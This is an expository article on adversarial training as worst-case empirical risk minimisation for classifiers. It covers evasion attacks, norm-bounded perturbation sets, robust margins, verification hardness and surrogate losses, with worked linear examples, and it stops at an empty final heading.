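# Adversarial training as empirical risk minimisation: scoring classifiers, the min-max objective and the generalisation gap

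## Learning a classifier from samples when inputs can be changed on purpose

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that its predictions stay correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the inputs. Like ordinary training, it looks for parameters that give a low average error on a set of labelled examples, but it measures the error after an opponent has altered each example to do the most harm possible within a fixed limit. Researchers have developed the method mostly on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness, and real attackers try to exploit it. The method draws on statistical learning theory, which studies when performance on a sample carries over to new data, and on robust optimisation, the search for decisions that perform well even in the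 worst case.

### Risk, and its estimate from a sample

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and assigns it to one of K classes. The standard theory assumes that each input and its label are drawn together from a probability distribution D. For handwritten digits, D describes which shapes people write, how often, and which digit each shape stands for. The same input can occur with different labels. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's sex from their height, where even the best possible rule makes mistakes.

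Whoever trains the classifier has only a sample S of n labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), not D itself. The theory assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same D and none influences another. This assumption is reasonable for digits from many different writers but not for drug discovery, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out, because chemists choose by hand which compounds to test.

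A loss ℓ puts a price on each prediction. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Write f_θ for the classifier with parameters θ. Its risk is the expected loss on a fresh example:

E_{(x,y)∼D} [ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

With the 0-1 loss this is just the probability of an error. Nobody can compute it, since nobody knows D. The average loss on the sample, or empirical risk, needs only the data at hand:

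(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation is the rule of choosing the θ that minimises this average, in the hope that the risk will also be small. Vapnik (1991) states the rule in this form in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* and counts least squares and maximum likelihood as instances of it. He and Alexey Chervonenkis developed most of the underlying theory, starting in Russia in the 1960s.

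A classifier can have a low average loss on the sample and still have a high risk. If θ is fixed before anyone looks at the sample, the average loss approaches the risk as n grows, by the law of large numbers. But training uses the sample to pick θ, so it tends to pick parameters that happen to do well on those n examples. For example, a classifier could store the whole sample in a table, return the stored label for any input in the table, and return class 1 for anything else. Its average loss on the sample is zero, provided no input appears there with two different labels. If there are ten equally common classes and fresh inputs practically never repeat old ones, its risk is 0.9, no better than guessing.

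Real networks can do much the same. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images. With the true labels, and with the usual safeguards against overfitting (data augmentation and weight decay) switched off, the same network also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on the test. Training accuracy was therefore identical in the two cases, although test accuracy differed by 76 points. A more recent experiment, *Memorization in image classification* (2026), found that networks that have perfectly memorised the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs, so a perfect fit determines the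 predictions at the sample points but leaves them largely undetermined elsewhere.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that, as n grows, the risk of the chosen parameters approaches the lowest risk in the class if and only if the sample average converges uniformly to the risk, meaning that the largest difference between the two over all parameters in the class shrinks to zero. Convergence for each θ separately is not enough, because minimisation selects the θ with the lowest sample average, which may be far below that θ's risk.

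### Adversarial examples

All of this assumes that the fresh example comes from D. Somebody who edits an email until it gets past the spam filter breaks that assumption, and then even the exact risk would not measure how well the filter performs. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field's first ten years, calls attacks of this kind evasion, where the attacker manipulates the input of an already trained classifier and does not change the training data.

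*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) treats evasion as an optimisation problem. The target is a detector that computes a score and flags a file as malicious when the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from a malicious file and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers the score fastest, staying within a maximum distance of the original. The attacker pushes the score as low as that distance allows, because the defender could catch a file that barely crosses the threshold by shifting the threshold a little. On malware in PDF files, the attack easily evaded both support vector machines and neural networks. An attacker without access to the detector can instead attack a substitute trained on similar data.

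In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the effect in image recognition and named the altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x, they searched for the smallest change δ such that x + δ was still a valid image and the network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found such an altered image that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

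Their measurements on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, show that this has little to do with memorisation. Two small networks had no errors on the training set and test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%, so by the ordinary standard they had learned well. Deliberate changes, typically of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced their accuracy to zero even on the training images. Random noise was far less harmful. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but about half the predictions were still right.

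Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability pockets in the input space that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Inputs that D almost never produces add almost nothing to the expected loss under D, so a network can have low risk and still be easy to fool. More samples from D would give a more precise estimate of that loss but little information about the pockets.

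### How large a change is

Most of the literature measures the size of a change δ with a norm. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute value among its coordinates, so a limit of ε on the ℓ∞ norm lets the adversary change every coordinate at once, each by at most ε.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 commonly limit changes to ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The denominator is 255 because computers usually store each colour value of a pixel in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is then divided by 255 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. This limit allows each colour value in every pixel to move up to eight steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

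The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms permit quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates. If an adversary changes every coordinate by 8/255, the most the ℓ∞ limit allows, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of that size would also let the adversary turn one black pixel completely white (length √3, about 1.73) and leave the rest of the image alone, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

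Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the ℓ∞ norm to explain why such small changes do so much damage. If the score is linear in the input, w·x, a change δ adds w·δ to it. Under the limit ε, the adversary gains most by setting each coordinate of δ to +ε or −ε, whichever matches the sign of the corresponding weight. If the weights have average magnitude m, the score then moves by εmd, which grows in proportion to d even though ε stays fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 96m, roughly the effect of switching 96 colour values from one end of the scale to the other. Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions to w·δ mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make them behave nearly linearly so that they are easy to train, and changes computed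 on the linear assumption fooled the networks they tested.

### From robust optimisation to adversarial training

Planning for the worst case is much older than adversarial examples. In robust optimisation, one defines a set of possible disturbances and picks the decision whose worst outcome over that set is best. Several groups applied this to classifiers in the 2000s. The clearest result concerns the support vector machine, a linear classifier usually trained by minimising a loss on the sample plus a penalty on the size of the weight vector w.

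*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) showed that this penalty protects against an adversary. Suppose the adversary may shift the training inputs by distances that sum to at most c, and that no linear rule separates the classes, so at least one example lies on the wrong side whatever the weights w. The adversary can then do no better than to shift one such example by the full distance c, which raises the total loss by exactly c times a norm of w. Minimising the worst-case loss is therefore the same problem as minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on w.

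Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget deliberately. Earlier robust classifiers had given every example its own set of disturbances, which they thought too conservative because it assumes that the worst happens to all examples at once. Adversarial training went back to separate sets, which fit evasion better because an attacker who edits one file uses up nothing needed to edit the next. Biggio and colleagues worried that realistic constraints were too complicated to fit into the min-max models of their day. For instance, someone who alters a PDF file can add content but cannot safely remove it, and a norm limit leaves out this kind of constraint.

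Adversarial training of neural networks began before there was a theory of it. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data, which brought the test error of a small MNIST network below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced their slow attack with a single gradient computation and trained on clean and altered images in equal measure. Their network's error rate on images altered by this attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error stayed at 86% or above, so the improvement depended on choosing the worst direction. They also noted that the procedure could be seen as minimising the worst-case error. Two 2015 papers, *Understanding Adversarial Training* by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban and *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, made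 this interpretation explicit and derived training methods from it.

Most later work builds on the formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who trace its origins to the statistician Abraham Wald. The goal is to find the parameters that minimise the expected loss when, for each example, an adversary picks the allowed change that maximises the loss. This has the same form as ordinary risk minimisation, except that it averages each example's worst-case loss. It also makes the aim of resisting attacks precise, because if the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. Trained with projected gradient descent, a many-step attack, as the adversary, their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks the team ran, which left the problem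 far from solved on CIFAR-10.

Evasion remains a standard category in security work. On 9 November 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which lists evasion as a keyword alongside data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse. Its abstract refers to mitigating attacks and managing their consequences, a more modest aim than ruling them out.

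Training a classifier this way, or judging a claim that someone else has done so, starts with specifying the classifier and the changes the adversary may make. The next step is to choose the loss for the learner and for the adversary. These choices define the worst-case risk under D and its average over the sample S, and so give training a definite problem to solve. The last step is to measure, on data kept out of training, how far the average over S understates the risk, and to look for a mathematical bound on that difference. Every later result depends on the earlier choices. For example, an accuracy measured at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm does not guarantee any particular accuracy at 16/255.

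## Specifying the scoring classifier and the changes an adversary may make

### Scores, ties and the margin

The classifier f_θ takes an input x in R^d and returns K real numbers, one score for each class. For a neural network, these are the outputs of the last layer, often called logits. The argmax rule predicts the class with the highest score. The simplest case is f(x) = Wx, where W has one row w_k per class and the score of class k is w_k·x.

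The margin compares the score of the true class y with its strongest rival:

M_θ(x, y) = f_θ(x)_y − max_{k≠y} f_θ(x)_k

A prediction is correct if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. If the margin is zero, another class ties with the true one, and the argmax rule alone does not determine which is predicted. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, count a prediction as correct only if the margin is positive, so a tie is an error. If ties counted as correct, a network that gives every class the score 0 on every input would never make a mistake.

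Adding the same constant to all K scores changes neither the prediction nor the margin, because the constant cancels in every difference between two scores. Multiplying all scores by a positive number a keeps their order, so the prediction stays the same, but the margin is also multiplied by a. Doubling the last layer's weights and any constant terms therefore doubles every margin without improving the classifier, so a margin of 5 in one network is not comparable with a margin of 5 in another.

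Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, equals log Σ_k exp(f_θ(x)_k − f_θ(x)_y). It depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score also leaves it unchanged, but multiplying the scores does change it. For example, multiplying the scores 1, 0.2 and −1.2 by ten leaves the prediction at class 1, but the cross-entropy falls from 0.44 to 0.0003 if the true class is 1 and rises from 2.6 to 22 if it is 3.

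With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters. We label the classes +1 and −1 and define g(x) as the score of class +1 minus the score of class −1. The prediction is the sign of g(x), and the margin for an example with label y is y·g(x). In the linear case g(x) = w·x, where w is the row of W for class +1 minus the row for class −1. Much of the theory of adversarial training uses this signed score.

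### The perturbation set and the robust margin

The perturbation set Δ is the set of changes δ that the adversary may add to x. It is also called the perturbation model or threat model. Usually Δ contains every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for some norm and limit ε. It includes δ = 0, so an example that the classifier gets wrong without any attack also counts as wrong under attack. For images, x + δ must also be a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1, which makes Δ slightly smaller for inputs with values near 0 or 1.

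The robust margin is the smallest margin the adversary can reach:

M_θ^Δ(x, y) = min_{δ∈Δ} M_θ(x + δ, y)

An example is robustly correct if the classifier predicts y on x + δ for every δ in Δ. This holds exactly when the robust margin is positive. If the robust margin is positive, every M_θ(x + δ, y) is at least as large, so every prediction is correct. Conversely, if every prediction is correct, then M_θ(x + δ, y) > 0 for every δ in Δ, including the δ where the minimum occurs, so the robust margin is positive. This second step requires the minimum to occur somewhere in Δ, which it does if the scores are continuous in x and Δ is closed and bounded, as a norm ball is. Without a minimum, the margins could all be positive and still come arbitrarily close to zero.

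Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, prove nearly the same statement with the sign reversed. They maximise the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class, and an adversarial example exists if the maximum is above zero. They treat a maximum of exactly zero as safe, whereas here it counts as an error.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

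For f(x) = Wx and a limit ε on the ℓ∞ norm, the robust margin has a formula, which Yin and colleagues derive. The margin at x + δ is the smallest value of (w_y − w_y′)·(x + δ) over the wrong classes y′. The robust margin is the minimum of this over δ as well, and since the order of two minima does not matter, one can fix the wrong class first and look for the worst δ against it. Write v = w_y − w_y′. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linear scores, the worst δ changes every coordinate by ε, here with the sign opposite to that of v_i. It lowers v·x by ε‖v‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Hence

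M^Δ(x, y) = min_{y′≠y} [ (w_y − w_y′)·x − ε‖w_y − w_y′‖₁ ]

With two classes and a signed score this becomes y w·x − ε‖w‖₁.

For other norms, only the last term changes, with ‖w_y − w_y′‖_* replacing the ℓ1 norm. The dual norm ‖v‖_* is the largest value of v·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, so an adversary with limit ε can reduce v·x by at most ε‖v‖_*. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

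Take three classes in the plane with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (−1, −1), and let ε = 0.2. The table gives the margin of each of four examples and its robust margin under each of the three norms.

| Input | True class | Scores | Clean margin | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ2 | Robust, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 1 | 1, 0.2, −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 1 | 0.5, 0.3, −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.08 | 0 |
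| (0.1, 0.8) | 2 | 0.1, 0.8, −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| (−0.6, 0.1) | 3 | −0.6, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0 |

All four clean margins are positive, so the clean error is 0 of 4. Under ℓ∞ changes, two robust margins are negative, so the adversarial error is 2 of 4. For the second example, w₁ − w₂ = (1, −1), and the worst change is (−0.2, 0.2), which moves the input to (0.3, 0.5), where class 2 scores 0.2 higher than class 1.

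The fourth example has twice the clean margin of the second but the same robust margin. Its rival is class 2, and w₃ − w₂ = (−1, −2) has ℓ1 norm 3, so the adversary can reduce the margin by 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the second example. For the same reason, the class with the smallest robust difference need not be the one with the second-highest score. At (0.5, −0.2), with true class 1, class 2 is second with a score of −0.2 and class 3 is last with −0.3, but the robust difference is 0.3 against class 2 and only 0.2 against class 3.

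Under ℓ1, the second and fourth examples have a robust margin of zero. The adversary can force a tie but nothing worse, so the adversarial error is 2 of 4 if ties count as errors and 0 of 4 otherwise. Exact ties are rare in real data.

### Choosing the norm and the limit

Dividing the clean difference by the dual norm gives the value of ε at which an attack on a linear classifier first succeeds. In the example under ℓ∞, the second input fails from ε = 0.1, the fourth from about 0.13, the third from 0.35 and the first from 0.4. The adversarial error therefore ranges from 0 to 4 out of 4, depending on ε. These thresholds, unlike the margins, stay the same if all weights are multiplied by a positive number.

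The choice of norm matters as much. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a network on MNIST against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. It classified 90.3% of test images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks of that size, but only 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 2 and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks with a limit of 10. They found that ℓ∞-trained networks tend to learn first-layer filters that act as thresholds. These protect well against ℓ∞ attacks because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 leaves them on the same side of 0.5, but they don't protect against an adversary with an ℓ1 limit of 10, who can turn ten pixels from black to white.

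This also explains why experiments on MNIST use an ℓ∞ limit about ten times as large as the one used on CIFAR-10. The largest sensible ε depends on the data, particularly on how far an input can move before it belongs to another class.

### When a permitted change alters the true label

The robust margin keeps the label y fixed while the input changes. This is right only if no perturbation in Δ alters the true class. If one does, the classifier has to assign y to an input that no longer belongs to class y.

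Half the smallest distance between two examples with different labels is a ceiling for ε, because at that radius the adversary can move both examples to the same point. In the four-point example, (0.5, 0.3) belongs to class 1 and (0.1, 0.8) to class 2, and their ℓ∞ distance is 0.5. At ε = 0.25 the adversary can move both to (0.3, 0.55). A classifier gives only one answer there, so no classifier can be robustly correct on both examples. An ε below this ceiling can still be too large, because an input can change its true class without coming near any other example in the sample.

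People have to judge whether an image's true class has changed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed 40 people a set of images that had been altered within a norm limit to change what they depict, and kept those that people now labelled differently. On these images, the networks that were more robust in the usual sense tended to agree with people less often. An earlier study on MNIST, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), made such images under two limits, one on the number of altered pixels and one on how far each pixel may change. On the images made under the first limit whose human label had changed, a network built to resist small changes was right 38% of the time, against 54% for a baseline network. Both studies looked for such images on purpose, so they show that norm limits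 in use are large enough to permit a change of class, but not how often an ordinary attack causes one.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that the standard ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 produce some invalid images, which no longer fit their original label, so 100% would not be a sensible target score on that benchmark. Its human study had only three participants, so any estimate of how many images are invalid is rough.

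For linear classifiers, one can separate the two kinds of attack exactly. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2026, first released in 2025), Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro study a two-class problem where the true label depends on w⋆·x and the trained classifier predicts the sign of ŵ·x. They call an attack consistent if it flips the prediction without changing w⋆·x, so δ must be perpendicular to w⋆.

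An unrestricted attack can flip the prediction if |ŵ·x| ≤ ε‖ŵ‖_*. A consistent attack gains nothing from the part of ŵ that points along w⋆, so the condition becomes

|ŵ·x| ≤ ε · min_μ ‖ŵ − μw⋆‖_*

where μ ranges over all real numbers. Under ℓ2, the minimum is just the length of the part of ŵ perpendicular to w⋆. For instance, let w⋆ point along the first axis and let ŵ = (0.8, 0.6). An unrestricted adversary can flip the prediction whenever |ŵ·x| is at most ε, but a consistent one only when it is at most 0.6ε. If ŵ points in exactly the same direction as w⋆, the classifier is perfect and no consistent attack exists. The usual adversarial error is still above zero in that case, since it counts inputs near the boundary that the adversary can push across, although their true class changes at the same moment.

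Vilucchio and colleagues define three error rates. The robust error allows every δ within the limit, the consistent robust error allows only those that leave w⋆·x unchanged, and the consistent boundary error also excludes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. For Gaussian inputs and labels without noise, the consistent robust error at ε equals the robust error at a smaller limit ρε, where ρ is the minimum above divided by ‖ŵ‖_*. In the example with ŵ = (0.8, 0.6), ρ is 0.6, so the robust error at ε = 0.1 overstates the effect of consistent attacks, which is given by the robust error at 0.06.

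If ε stays fixed while d grows, the probability that a consistent attack exists tends to 1 for a typical classifier that is not perfectly aligned with w⋆. To keep the problem from becoming trivial, Vilucchio and colleagues shrink ε in proportion to d^(−1/q), where q is the exponent of the dual norm, which gives 1/√d for ℓ2 and 1/d for ℓ∞. Their inputs have a length of about 1, and a consistent ℓ2 attack needs an ε of roughly 1/√d to flip half of the predictions. For a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072, that is 0.018, or less than 2% of the input's length. Under their assumptions, even the best possible estimate of w⋆ from a finite sample is slightly off, so a trained classifier cannot be perfectly aligned with it.

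More training data lowered all three errors. The effect of adding parameters was less clear. In a variant where the classifier receives transformed features instead of the original variables, adding features at first lowered the consistent robust error and left the consistent boundary error flat or slightly higher. In the limit of extremely many features, both trends reversed. Whether larger models are more robust therefore depends on which error one measures and how large the models already are.

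Keeping w⋆·x exactly constant is stricter than keeping the label, since an input can move closer to the true boundary without crossing it. The consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on the error under label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error is an upper bound. Nobody knows the true scoring rule for photographs, so only the upper bound is available. The practical safeguard is to choose an ε small enough that people agree the class is unchanged.

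### Several perturbation sets at once

A real attacker need not keep to one norm, so we can let Δ be the union of several perturbation sets, each with its own norm and ε. The robust margin over a union is the smallest of the robust margins over its parts, so an example is robustly correct for the union exactly when it is robustly correct for every part. For a linear classifier, this means replacing ε‖w_y − w_y′‖_* in the formula with the largest such term across these sets.

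On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues combined three sets of allowed changes: those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 and an ℓ1 norm of at most 12. None of these sets contains another. The ℓ2 limit, for example, permits a large change to one colour value but not a change of 0.03 to all of them. They compared a network trained against ℓ∞ changes alone with one trained by their own method, which picks the most harmful of the three kinds of step at each stage of the attack.

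| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Trained against ℓ∞ | Trained against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 57.3% | 64.3% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 16.0% | 53.0% |
| All attacks | 15.6% | 47.0% |

Training against the union lowered clean accuracy by about two points and accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by about three, and tripled the accuracy against all attacks together. The last row counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, so it can never be higher than the lowest accuracy in the rows above. It can be lower, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

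Testing with a single norm still overstates robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that their worst-case accuracy over several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than their ℓ∞ accuracy. Union accuracy remains low on harder data sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23%, up from 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. Such figures are comparable only if the limits match, and they often do not. For CIFAR-10, *S2O* (2026) uses two sets of limits, one with 2/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, and the other with 8/255 and 1.5.

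Adding more sets to the union can reduce robustness to changes in the other sets. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured this effect for 21 attacks, starting from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 model. Training against norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which alter properties of the image as a whole, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones. Δ should therefore include only the changes that a plausible attacker can make.

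### Why deep networks need bounds

The linear formula works because the signs of the weights give the worst δ against each wrong class. For a deep network, the K − 1 wrong classes can still be treated separately, as Robey and colleagues do, but each of these problems is hard. Yin and colleagues point out that even with one hidden layer, the adversary has to maximise a function that is not concave, so a search that only moves uphill can get stuck below the highest point.

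Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is linear in x and the minimum is easy to find. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and many of them may occur within Δ. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites earlier work showing that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The paper itself proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to find the smallest successful change, measured in ℓ1, even to within a factor of about ln n.

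Verification is hard even for narrow networks. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), checking that every input in a given set leads to an acceptable output is coNP-complete (its complement is NP-complete) for ReLU networks only four units wide. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be easier to check. Still, the early exact methods were very slow. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that one of them, Reluplex, could take several hours on a single example for a network with 5 inputs and 300 units.

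In practice, people bound the robust margin from above or below. The margin at x + δ is an upper bound for any δ in Δ, because the robust margin is the minimum over Δ. If an attack such as PGD finds a margin of zero or less, the example is not robustly correct, but if it fails to find one, a better attack might still succeed. A lower bound comes from replacing the minimisation with an easier problem whose minimum is no larger. If that minimum is positive, the example is proved robustly correct. Otherwise, it may or may not be. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the proportion of examples proved robustly correct and the accuracy under attack.

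The difference can be large. When Maini and colleagues searched for good training settings on MNIST, nearly all the resulting networks kept more than 50% accuracy when tested only with gradient-based attacks. After they added one gradient-free attack, most of the networks trained by the two simpler methods fell below 50%.

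## Choosing the loss for the learner and for the adversary

### Losses that gradient steps can lower

Gradient methods cannot minimise the 0-1 loss, even though it counts the errors under attack that the learner wants to reduce. These methods change θ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, but a small change in θ almost never moves a margin across zero. The 0-1 loss therefore almost always stays constant, and its gradient is zero wherever it exists. The loss is also 1 whether the margin is −0.01 or −100, so it does not distinguish an example that is barely misclassified from one that is badly misclassified.

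Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, usually cross-entropy, which depends on all K scores. Write m for the margin M_θ(x, y). Two other surrogates, the ramp and the hinge, depend only on m:

ramp: min(1, max(0, 1 − m/ρ))

hinge: max(0, 1 − m)

The ramp is 1 for every error, falls linearly as the margin rises from 0 to a chosen width ρ, and is 0 beyond that. The hinge has the same slope as a ramp with ρ = 1 but keeps growing as the margin falls below 0. Cross-entropy, defined earlier through score differences, is often easier to read when written in terms of probabilities. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(f_θ(x)_k) / Σ_j exp(f_θ(x)_j), and cross-entropy equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class.

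The table gives these losses for the linear classifier used earlier, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (−1, −1), taking ρ = 1.

| Input | True class | Margin | 0-1 | Ramp | Hinge | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy / log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 1.35 |
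| (1, 0.2) | 3 | −2.2 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.64 | 3.82 |

The ramp and the hinge are never below the 0-1 loss, since both are at least 1 when m ≤ 0. Cross-entropy with the natural logarithm can be below it, as in the third row, where the loss on an error is only 0.94. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of Σ_k exp(f_θ(x)_k − f_θ(x)_y), in which the true class contributes exp(0) = 1. If the prediction is wrong, some other class has a score at least as high and contributes at least 1 more, so the sum is at least 2 and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.693. Dividing by log 2 therefore turns cross-entropy into an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. Training code omits the division because it doesn't change which θ is best, but it is needed to get an error bound from a cross-entropy value.

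### The bound survives the maximum

Suppose a surrogate, scaled if necessary, is at least as large as the 0-1 loss on every input. Let L(δ) be the surrogate at x + δ and E(δ) the 0-1 loss there. Choose a δ′ in Δ at which E is largest. Then

max L(δ) ≥ L(δ′) ≥ E(δ′) = max E(δ)

where both maxima run over Δ. The worst-case surrogate loss is therefore at least the worst-case 0-1 loss on each example, and averaging over examples preserves the inequality. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves this for two classes and any loss φ(m) that never increases with the margin, as long as φ(0) is positive. The adversarial error is then at most the average worst-case loss divided by φ(0). For two-class cross-entropy, φ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) and φ(0) is again log 2.

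For instance, if the average worst-case cross-entropy is 0.1, the adversarial error is at most 0.1/0.693, or 14.4%. Once the average reaches 0.693, the bound is 100%, which every classifier satisfies.

An adversary who makes the margin as small as possible also maximises the ramp and hinge losses, so the worst-case value of either loss is its value at the robust margin. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact for two classes. With three or more classes, it no longer holds for cross-entropy, because classifiers with the same margin can have different cross-entropies. For a given margin m, cross-entropy lies between log(1 + e^(−m)) and log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)). It is near the lower end when only one wrong class has a competitive score, and at the upper end when all wrong classes are tied.

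### An adversary can maximise cross-entropy and miss an error

In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the learner minimises the same loss that the adversary maximises. Robey and colleagues object that an adversary who maximises an upper bound on the error may end up at a point where the bound is high but there is no error. The learner may still sensibly minimise an upper bound, since the error must be small wherever the bound is small.

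Their example compares two outputs an adversary might be able to produce for the same input. With ten classes, an offset of 0.01 and class 1 as the true class, the outputs are as follows.

| Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11, 0.09, then 0.1 for each of the other eight | −log 0.11 = 2.21 | class 1, correct |
| 0.49, 0.51, then 0 for each of the other eight | −log 0.49 = 0.71 | class 2, wrong |

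An adversary who maximises cross-entropy picks the first output and misses the error. Cross-entropy is high there because the classifier is very unsure, yet its best guess is still right. (Finite scores cannot give a probability of exactly zero, but they can come as close as one likes.)

Robey and colleagues give a linear classifier that can produce both kinds of output within the adversary's reach of a single input, a possibility the example does not establish. The classifier has two input variables and three classes, with w₁ = (0, −1), w₂ = (−1, 0) and w₃ = (1, 0). The input is (0, −1), its true class is 1, and the adversary has an ℓ2 limit of 0.8. The change that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8). It brings the scores to 0.2, 0 and 0, with a cross-entropy of 0.97, and the prediction is still correct. The change (0.57, 0.57) gives the scores 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier predicts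 class 3, although the cross-entropy is only 0.92. Cross-entropy is higher for the first change because both wrong classes end up with scores close to that of the true class, while the second change lowers the score of class 2 as it raises class 3 above class 1.

With two classes, cross-entropy is a strictly decreasing function of the margin, so maximising it also minimises the margin and finds an error if there is one. With K classes, a correct prediction gives the true class a probability above 1/K, so its cross-entropy is below log K. Any change that raises the loss to log K or more has therefore caused an error. Cross-entropy can be arbitrarily large on correct predictions only if the number of classes grows without limit, which qualifies Robey and colleagues' statement that the surrogate can be arbitrarily large while the 0-1 loss is zero. A loss between log 2 and log K can come from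 either a correct or an incorrect prediction. This range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and up to 4.61 for a hundred.

### How much of the guarantee remains

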